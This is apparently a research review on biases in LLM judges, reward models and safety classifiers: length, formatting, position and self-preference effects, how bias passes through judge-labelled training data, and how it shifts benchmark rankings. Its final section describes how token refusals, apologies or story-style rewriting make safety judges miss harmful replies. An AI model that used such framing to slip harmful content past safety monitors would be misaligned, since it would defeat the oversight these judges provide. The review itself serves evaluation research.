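Changing the data helped much more than changing the loss. With a conventional loss that compares two answers at a time, the new examples reduced the reward model's share of overturned verdicts from 33.3% to 14.4%. Changing only the loss reduced it to 30.4%. OffsetBias pairs, used with the conventional loss, reduced it to 29.6%, but they were not designed for these cues.

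The training appears to have overcorrected. A judge that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate with and without them, but both models were more accurate when the cues appeared. In most of the tests, the worse answer carries the cue, so a judge can gain accuracy by marking down answers that contain it. The models would have learned to do this from the training examples, because GPT-4o put most of the cues only in rejected answers. Counting overturned verdicts does not reveal this problem, but a test with cues on the better answer would help to reveal it.

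The correction data also lowered the judge's accuracy on all four general benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 3.7 points. The reward model gained more than 3 points on two of them but lost 4 on JudgeBench and 1 on the other. The judge did worse with more correction data. When there were as many new pairs as ordinary ones, its score on one benchmark fell to 53.2%, compared with 61.6% without them, while overturned verdicts stayed at about 12%.

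### Changing the objective and keeping the data

Another approach leaves the preference data alone. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They then trained a small network f to predict its scores from the length of the answer alone. Finally, they trained the two in turns, with the reward model minimising:

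−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |correlation(r, f(length))|

The first term rewards agreement with the labels, and the second penalises scores that length can predict. The small network keeps adjusting to any remaining link between scores and length. In the ordinary reward model, scores rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would penalise very long answers too heavily.

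| Starting model and training | Longer answer is right | Shorter answer is right | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The correction narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 to 8 points for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The gap narrowed because the models made more mistakes when the longer answer was right. Removing all correlation with length may also go too far, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer longer answers because they explain more.

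### What a successful correction leaves open

Adding a bias by changing the preference data shows that such data are sufficient to produce it, but removing a bias does not show where it came from. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced position and length bias by editing judges' activations and note that reversing the edits could strengthen a bias, but that would not mean the original bias came from such edits.

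Park, Jwa and colleagues assume that judges' biases come from pretraining and instruction tuning. They also suggest that preference data add to the problem, because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers and tends to write at length. Their results are compatible with either source. UltraFeedback provides stronger evidence that preference data contribute, because the bias largely disappeared when formatted pairs were deleted from the original data. A similar test of a commercial judge would require the company's preference data and the model as it was before preference training.

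### When judges label the next round of data

If a biased judge labels preference data, a model trained on those labels may learn the bias. If that model then labels data for the next one, the bias could grow with each generation.

GPT-4's choices show how strongly such labels can favor formatting. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 42.8% of the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, and in 16.8% of those it rejected. In human votes on Chatbot Arena, the shares were 7.6% and 4.5%. The two sets of answers came from different models, so the comparison is rough. The gap in UltraFeedback is much smaller, possibly because GPT-4 was instructed to rate helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately.

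Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence that a labeller's length bias passes to the model trained on its labels. They took 8,000 pairs of answers and replaced the human labels with the choices of either the ordinary or the corrected reward model. Qwen2.5 7B's answers averaged 254 tokens after DPO on the ordinary reward model's labels and 174 after DPO on the corrected one's. The pairs and training settings were the same, so the labels caused the difference.

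*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used one model, based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, to generate and judge its own training data. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. It also compared pairs of its own judgments of the same answer and picked the better one. The model was then trained with DPO on both the preferred answers and the preferred judgments, and the new model repeated the process.

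After one round, the model's biases in comparing judgments had grown sharply. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63.0%. It preferred whichever judgment came first in 68% of comparisons, up from 44%. After two rounds, its average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7. Its agreement with GPT-4 about which answers were better mostly improved over the same period, so a judge can become more accurate while also becoming more biased.

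The growth in position bias is unexpected, because none of the DPO examples involved comparing two things in one prompt. It may have grown because the new model's judgments were more alike, with most scores near the maximum, which would leave more close calls where position could affect the result. The study did not measure whether the judge's length bias grew. It limited length when choosing training pairs, and without that limit, answers in the fourth round averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003. The evidence comes from one small model trained as a judge for two rounds.

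Labels can even carry preferences that are unrelated to the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of numbers. A copy of the model, told to love a particular animal, then chose between the lists. Training the first model on those choices shifted its preference towards that animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect in 17 of 48 settings when models learned from a judge's scores. The shifts were small, and none was detectable when the judge came from another model family. A preference for long or formatted answers doesn't depend on a hidden signal like this, because length and formatting are visible in the text.

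The claim that these biases build up across generations of commercial models still rests mostly on argument. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased outputs flow back into text and feedback data, compounding the biases. It cites evidence that many biases are stronger in newer models, but those models differ from older ones in too many ways for this to establish the cause. *One Bias After Another* finds that reward models can favour an option because of its position in a list in the question, and argues that RLHF could pass this bias on to chat models.

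A bias compounds only if each judge passes on a stronger bias than it received. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 points. If each generation multiplied the lead by 1.5, the judge three generations later would pick the longer answer 80% of the time. If each generation halved the lead, that judge would pick it 51% of the time. Fresh human labels or corrective pairs could reduce this multiplier below 1. Lukassen and colleagues' comparison of older and newer judges suggests that some biases have shrunk.

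## How far do the biases change benchmark rankings?

Judge biases rarely reverse a large gap between two systems, but they can reorder systems of similar quality, which are often found at the top of a leaderboard. How many places change depends heavily on the judge. In one study from November 2026, two judges ranked nine chatbots almost exactly as human voters did, while another judge's ranking had little in common with the voters'.

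### From verdicts to a ranking

A benchmark can rank systems by win rate (the share of comparisons each one wins) or by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the verdicts. The fit gives each system a strength θ, and system X beats system Y with probability sigmoid(θ_X − θ_Y).

Some biases do not change the ranking. A judge that scores every answer one point too low lowers every system equally, and a constant preference for the first answer largely cancels out if every pair is judged in both orders. A bias towards a feature such as length can change the ranking, because some systems write longer answers than others. Suppose X is stronger than Y by 0.2 in log-odds and should win 55% of their comparisons. If Y writes longer answers and the judge's length bias adds 0.4 to its log-odds, Y wins 55% instead. The same judge would rank the two systems correctly if their answers were equally long.

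Random errors also distort win rates, but they don't favour either system. If a judge with no length bias picked at random in 30% of the comparisons, X's win rate would fall from 55% to 53.5%, and X would still beat the other system given enough comparisons. Collecting more verdicts reduces this kind of error, but it leaves the length bias in place and makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Length-controlled win rates

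The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, which has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed how easily length could change the results. Compared with its own ordinary answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to write at length.

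Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + h)

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of d across the instructions. The coefficient φ measures the effect of length. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an extremely long answer gets little more credit than a very long one. The last term, h, accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

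For example, suppose a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the instructions and 400 characters longer on the other half. The standard deviation of d is then 200, so d/s is 2 for the longer answers and tanh(2) is 0.96. Let θ be 0.1, φ be 0.6 and h be zero. The model wins sigmoid(0.1) = 52.5% of comparisons on the first half and sigmoid(0.1 + 0.58) = 66.3% on the second, or 59.4% overall. With the length term set to zero, its overall win rate is 52.5%. Length therefore accounts for about 7 of the 9 percentage points by which its win rate exceeded 50%.

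With this correction, the baseline's results varied only from 41.9% when it was concise to 51.6% when it was wordy. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Because 0.94 was already high, length bias had not reordered the whole leaderboard. The bigger problem was that developers could raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

### Style control for human votes

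LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to people's votes in August 2024, in an analysis titled *Does Style Matter?* It added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + β · x)

In this formula, x contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and β contains their effects on the vote. The adjusted ranking uses only θ. If A is 0.05 stronger than B and its style adds 0.15, A wins 55% of the votes, but its adjusted win rate is 51%.

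When the leaderboard was adjusted for answer length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. People cast the votes, so the result also shows that human voters reward style. A judge that favored long, formatted answers exactly as much as voters do would match the unadjusted leaderboard, not the adjusted one. Whether its preference for style counts as a bias depends on which leaderboard is the standard.

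### Do the controls remove real quality?

Longer answers are often better, but the regression doesn't separate useful length from padding. It measures the longer answer's advantage when the same two systems are compared, then deducts that advantage from whichever system writes more. In Soumik's truncation test, every judge usually preferred a complete answer to a shortened one, so some of this advantage is deserved.

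In the worked example, the raw win rate is 59.4% and the length-controlled rate is 52.5%. If half the length effect reflects useful content, the fair rate is about 56%. When the proportions of content and bias are unknown, the two figures are better read as a range than as a wrong answer and its correction. If two systems keep the same order under both, length is unlikely to explain the ranking. Formatting effects can also mix useful content with bias.

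Controls also adjust only for features that someone has measured. If a control covers only length, a system that benefits from flattery or a confident tone keeps that advantage, and may rise in the rankings as wordier systems fall.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judges' preferences with tests of world knowledge, instruction-following and safety, and found no correlation. They concluded that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. They also found that instruction tuning affected scores on these tests more than preference training did. Preference training might therefore improve a model's standing with judges without making it much more capable or safer.

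The missing correlation does not by itself show that the judges are biased. Chat benchmarks are supposed to measure qualities that a multiple-choice test of knowledge leaves out, such as clarity and tone, so a perfectly fair judge could also produce a different ranking. But the missing correlation means that a good score from a judge is a poor substitute for testing whether a model is accurate or safe.

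### Five judges, five sets of results

For *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025, covering nine systems, and had five judges compare the answers people had voted on. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order usually counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts.

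The comparison of rankings uses Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.889 means that 34 pairs match and 2 are reversed.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | τ with the human ranking | Reversed pairs, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
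| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, because earlier work suggested that judges can disagree with people on many individual answers and still rank systems in much the same order. The median was 0.667. The prediction held for two judges and clearly failed for GPT-6 Luna.

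The kappas understate how well the judges agree with people. The study left out battles that people had called a tie, but it counted every tie from a judge as a disagreement, and ties made up 12–22% of each judge's final verdicts. GPT-6 Luna's low result may also come from running with reasoning turned off. Han and Kim could not separate the effect of that setting from the effect of the model.

More capable judges did not match voters better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reversed more pairs than the older and cheaper Haiku 4.5. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this.

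### Bias or noise?

A low rank correlation (τ) isn't enough to show that a judge is biased. Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with people as often as the real ones did but made their errors at random, and every real judge's τ fell within the range its simulated counterpart produced. With only nine systems, random errors can reorder a ranking about as much as a consistent preference can.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored Anthropic's systems about 10 percentage points higher than voters did, with a tie counting as half a win, and GPT-6 Luna scored them 24.5 points higher. Voters had put Anthropic's three systems in the last three places. Moving all three above the other six would reverse 18 pairs, so GPT-6 Luna's preference for them could alone account for most of the 15 pairs it reversed. The Opus and Sonnet judges moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth.

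Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also differed from the voters, scoring Anthropic's systems 10 to 11 points lower and Google's 13 to 16 points higher. This barely affected their rankings, because voters already ranked Anthropic's systems at the bottom and Google's first and fourth. A judge's ranking can therefore correlate highly with the voters' ranking even when their scores differ greatly, if the judge exaggerates an order they share.

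Part of that exaggeration may come from noise in individual votes rather than a difference in taste. Noise pulls every system's win rate towards 50%, so a more consistent judge with the same preferences would score popular systems higher than voters do, and unpopular systems lower. This can't explain why Opus and GPT-6 Luna raised the scores of Anthropic's low-ranked systems, because less noise would have lowered them.

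The number of verdicts needed for a stable result also helps separate noise from systematic error. On 23 system pairs with a clear difference in the human votes, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human preference reliably on 22. With human votes, it took at least 50 to do so on eight of the pairs. Sonnet failed to reproduce the preference reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested. More verdicts should have helped if noise had been the only problem, but on some of these pairs the judge preferred the other system.

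### What agreement between judges is worth

Researchers without human votes sometimes repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this check on 23 pairs of systems that differed significantly in human votes.

| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a clear conclusion | Conclusions that matched the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
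| GPT-6 Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna agrees with either of the others | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of that gain came from discarding GPT-6 Luna's mistakes, and it left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't help because they made the same mistake. A majority vote of all five judges (τ = 0.778) did worse than either Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Frequent disagreement between two judges suggests that at least one is unreliable, but agreement doesn't show that both are right.

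Judges also tend to disagree with human voters on the same battles. When Haiku, Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna all chose a winner, all three contradicted the human vote in 15.8% of battles. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. A shared bias could explain the gap, but so could mistaken votes, since each battle is judged against a single vote. Suppose three judges always pick the better answer, and voters pick the worse one 16% of the time. All three judges then contradict the vote in 16% of battles, while independence would predict only 0.4%. Han and Kim think noise in the votes explains much of their result, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when votes were combined for each pair of systems.

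Arena (formerly LMArena) found the same pattern with a larger panel in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 and agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

How bad this is depends on how reliable the voters are. If a voter picks the answer most people would prefer 75% of the time, a match of 60.6% implies that the unanimous panel sided with most people in about 71% of battles. If voters pick that answer only 61% of the time, which is possible when two strong systems give similar answers, the panel could have sided with most people in nearly every battle. Collecting several votes on each battle would help show how reliable the voters are.

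Even perfectly reliable votes would only measure what people like. Voters may not notice a false statement in a well-presented answer, so a judge that correctly marks down a popular but inaccurate answer would disagree with them, while a judge that shares their weakness for style would look well aligned with them. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

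### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference helps only one system or one company's systems, so it can change a ranking even when the judge has no general bias toward length or formatting. According to Arena, the judges in its comparison chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. If that is a relative increase, a model that won 40% of its battles when people voted would win 68% when it was the judge.

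In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured a related bias, in which judges favour other models from their own family. They used large and small versions of four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, so that no judge graded its own answers. The usual measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available support and the other families 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. For the Yi judge, the gap was −0.4 points.

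That comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were also the strongest. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen 54.4%, so the Qwen judge's lift for its own family was 7.6 points. Yi's judge gave its own family 49.7%, compared with 42.1% from the others, which is the same lift. Yi's judge was as partial as Qwen's but had appeared unbiased because Yi's answers were weaker. Across the four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. The lift remained after the researchers adjusted for blind human verdicts on some of the same pairs.

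A lift of that size would matter on a crowded leaderboard. Eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in AlpacaEval's top ten were smaller than 6.7 points, and the median gap was 1.09. The lift and the gaps are measured with different kinds of score, so this comparison doesn't show that family preference reordered AlpacaEval. In the study, adding a judge related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel that represented all four families equally.

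Position bias can be mistaken for family preference in such a panel. Gemma on its own disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3% of comparisons, but it also changed its choice in 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random errors can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, independently of the order, changes its choice in 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than 50%. Gemma was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Awuni and colleagues treated the changed pairs as ties, which removes a constant position bias but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

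### Self-preference under rubrics

With a rubric, the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that rubrics produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparisons but did not eliminate it. On LiveCodeBench, where software can check whether a program passes each test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to mark a failed test as passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. This ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. On a benchmark of simple instructions, only two of twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

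The study also estimated the effect on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations scored out of 100. It compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five large judges, adjusting for each judge's overall strictness. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B hardly changed theirs.

However, a ranking depends only on the differences between systems' scores. GPT-5 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.0 points, so GPT-5's lead over Claude grew by 2.6 points rather than 4.6. The reference may also be inaccurate, because the five large judges may share mistakes. Combining several judges reduced self-preference on the benchmark of simple instructions but did not eliminate it.

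Weak judging can look like self-preference in chat models as well as in base models. A model may choose its own wrong answer simply because it judges it to be correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used judges' votes for other models' wrong answers as a baseline, and only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. The rubric study tried to rule out a similar explanation by grouping the programs by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell, but was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups with suitable GPT-5 programs.

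### Correcting several biases at once

AlpacaEval's correction deals only with length. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, extended the Bradley-Terry formula to cover several biases:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)

Here γ is the advantage of the first position and λ is the judge's preference for each system, including systems from the judge's own family. The model also includes a term for length and was fitted to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench.

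| Bias | Estimate | Win rate between two equal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | 60% for the related system |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | +0.163 | 54% for the longer answer |
| First position | −0.165 | 46% for the first answer |

The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.80. If there were no ties, they put 10% of system pairs in opposite orders. Position bias contributed to the change because systems weren't shown equally often in each position. For example, Claude-v1 was shown second far more often than first, while the opposite was true of Llama-13B. Running every comparison in both orders would have removed this imbalance without a statistical model.

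The individual estimates need some caution. The published 95% interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because the interval would be centred on the estimate only if the upper end were −0.076. The same-family estimate has no interval. Katoch and colleagues also report that systems from affiliated providers gained most from the correction, although removing a preference in their favour should have lowered them. Other parts of the correction may have outweighed that effect, but the paper doesn't explain the result. The τ of 0.80 measures how much the correction changed the ranking, but the paper doesn't compare the corrected ranking with human votes, so it's unclear how much the ranking improved.

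### Sharing the work among judges

Another approach is to use several judges and let their differences cancel. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then score all the answers from 1 to 10. The last column averages the five judges' scores.

| System | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Mean |
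|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, Llama ranked Claude first, and Gemini and Claude both ranked Gemini first. Qwen gave itself and Gemini the same top score, although every other judge put Qwen last. The other judges agreed on the top three systems and disagreed only about their order.

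CyclicJudge rotates the judges across each system's answers. With five scores per question, each system writes five answers, and each answer goes to a different judge. This requires no more scoring than giving all five answers to one judge. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of this size and compared the results with the ranking from the full set of scores. The top system differed from the one in the full ranking in 51% of samples scored by one judge, 27% of samples where all five judges scored a single answer to each question, and 20% of samples scored by rotating judges.

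The two best systems were only 0.03 points apart on average, so swapping them is hardly a mistake, and these figures are less alarming than they sound. On a mental health benchmark with larger gaps between the systems, four of the five judges produced the same ranking, and the top system stayed the same when the judges rotated.

Rotating the judges removes only the differences between them. Zhu and colleagues use the panel's average as their standard, so a bias that every judge shares becomes part of the standard. If the judges learned similar biases about length or formatting from similar preference data, a rotating panel would produce a stable ranking that still reflected those biases.

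## How do the biases affect safety evaluations?

A judge's response to tone can change the result of a safety evaluation. Some judges rate a harmful answer as safer when it opens with an apology, and some safety classifiers miss more harmful answers when the text reads like a story. The best recent judges make few such mistakes on ordinary replies. Researchers have rarely tested whether preference training causes these errors, and unfamiliar test data could explain several of them.

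### What a safety judge decides

A safety judge may decide whether an answer is harmful, whether a model refused a request, or which of two answers is safer. Developers use these verdicts to calculate headline figures, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts a refusal as correct if the request is harmful and as over-refusal if it is harmless. The grading prompt instructs the judge to treat a reply as an answer, not a refusal, if it opens with a disclaimer but then provides the harmful content. Without this rule, a judge could get most cases right just by recognising the tone of a refusal, but it would fail when the tone and the content don't match.

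Small differences between judges can change a safety evaluation's main result. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, compared two judges on 2,880 replies. They disagreed on 151 (5.2%). Only the judge the study adopted classified the reply as a refusal in 133 of those cases, and only the other judge did in the remaining 18. Switching to the other judge would therefore lower the overall refusal rate by (133 − 18) / 2,880, or 4 percentage points.

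Recent judges can be accurate at identifying refusals and harmful compliance. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 replies, with a kappa of 0.91 for refusals and 0.86 for harmful compliance.

### Apologies and padding

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges from five model families which of two answers was safer, using 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about topics such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that had an apology for being unable to respond added at the start. The two were otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the edited copy won minus the share it lost.

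In another test, closer to real use, the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of two models and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table shows the results for seven of the judges. A positive number means the apology raised the model's win rate.

| Judge | Apology, copy test | Apology, change in win rate | Padding, copy test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
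| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 71% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo showed the largest effect, choosing the apologetic copy almost every time (98%, according to the paper's summary). The changes in win rate were much smaller because answers from two different models usually differ in other ways too. As with position bias, an apology can decide a close comparison without changing a clear one. A shift of 15 points could still change which of two similar models looks safer. Answer order moved win rates even more, by up to 29 points.

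Agreement with people did not predict whether a judge would favour apologetic answers. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but strongly favoured the apologetic copies, while Command R Plus hardly reacted to them and agreed with people least. If most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will often agree with people for the wrong reason. Some of the disagreement between judges and people may also arise because the human annotators had detailed training in what counts as safe, while the judges had only a short prompt with two examples.

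Random variation was a smaller problem. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated the judgments at temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, more than any other judge. But no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points, because random changes mostly cancel out, unlike the effects of a preference for apologies.

Padding changed win rates by at most 2 points, and in the copy test seven of the 11 judges marked the padded answers down. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that this contradicts the idea that preference training makes judges favour long answers. But their grading prompt may have contributed to the result, because one of its two examples pairs an answer with a wordier paraphrase and labels them a tie. A judge might also rate a longer version of a harmful answer as more harmful, even if it favours long answers when grading quality.

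Judges probably prefer apologies because models often apologise when they refuse, which links apologies to safe answers. A judge could learn this link from preference data that reward such refusals or from instruction tuning on example refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test which stage of training was responsible.

### What a jury can fix

A jury of several judges can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries that decided by majority vote. One, with the larger model from each family, agreed with people 71% of the time, the same as the best single judge.

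Their most robust jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose Claude and Llama partly because they leaned towards opposite positions. This jury was much less sensitive to the edits than most single judges and agreed with people 70% of the time. But the researchers seem to have chosen its members using results from the same tests, so it might do worse on new data.

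Apologies and answer order still affected the jury's verdicts. In the copy test, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured apologies by 46 points and Llama 3 70B by 66, so they could outvote Command R Plus. A majority vote can't remove a bias that most judges share, which also limits how useful voting is for comparing and ranking systems.

### When the harmful text stays the same

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on judges that label one reply at a time as safe or unsafe. They added a short piece of text before or after each of 300 harmful replies, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. When the added text began with a token refusal, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4%. With a majority vote over three verdicts on each reply, GPT-4o-mini still got 18.2% wrong, so most of its errors were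 not random.

Additions that changed only the tone had much less effect. They overturned 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on average, and no more than 0.6% for most other judges. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to react mainly to the claim that the model is refusing, even when the rest of the reply contradicts it.

These errors could also distort comparisons between models. The token refusal overturned 39% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, but 8% on replies from GPT-4. If both models began their harmful answers with a token refusal, the judge would miss far more of Vicuna's.

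The grading prompt strongly affected the error rate. With the first prompt, GPT-4o-mini had an error rate of 19.9%, even though the prompt included a rule, much like the one in *Safety Mid-Training*, that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, cut the rate to 1.7%. The model was the same in both cases, so its training can't fully explain the errors. Training may still have created a tendency that the first prompt failed to suppress, but Zhou, Ye and colleagues did not test this.

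### The same answer told as a story

Style can also mislead models built to detect harmful content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety classifiers on 100 answers, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote the answers as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed how harmful the answers were. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed.

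| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they read like stories. HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also raised fewer false alarms on harmless stories, so the style seems to have made them less likely to label any answer harmful, but Llama Guard 3 raised slightly more. Each answer counts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

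Bullet points barely changed the number of missed harms, even though many judges favour lists when they compare the quality of answers. Preference data also probably did not directly cause the errors on stories, because developers tuned these classifiers to label harmful content rather than to choose the better of two answers. Stories may have been rare in the classifiers' training data. Eiras and colleagues tested neither explanation.

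### How false alarms inflate success rates

Researchers also use safety judges in adversarial tests, which measure how often deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, four safety classifiers often did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on one group of replies, compared with 83% on the original answers in Eiras and colleagues' test.

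This doesn't mean that safety judges are close to guessing in general, because the sample included only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed most of the clear refusals. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies (22%) as harmful, so most of the sample was harmless replies that the other judge had misclassified.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes the judges' errors to unfamiliar data, because the attacks, the models and the topics can all produce text unlike the examples used to validate the judges. But the 45% result came from replies to unaltered harmful requests, so distorted text from the attacks can't be the only cause. The selection of hard cases probably matters too. The study did not examine preference training.

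False alarms can greatly inflate the reported success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags at least one reply. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If a researcher collects 100 harmless replies to one request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A model that never complied would then appear to have complied with most requests.

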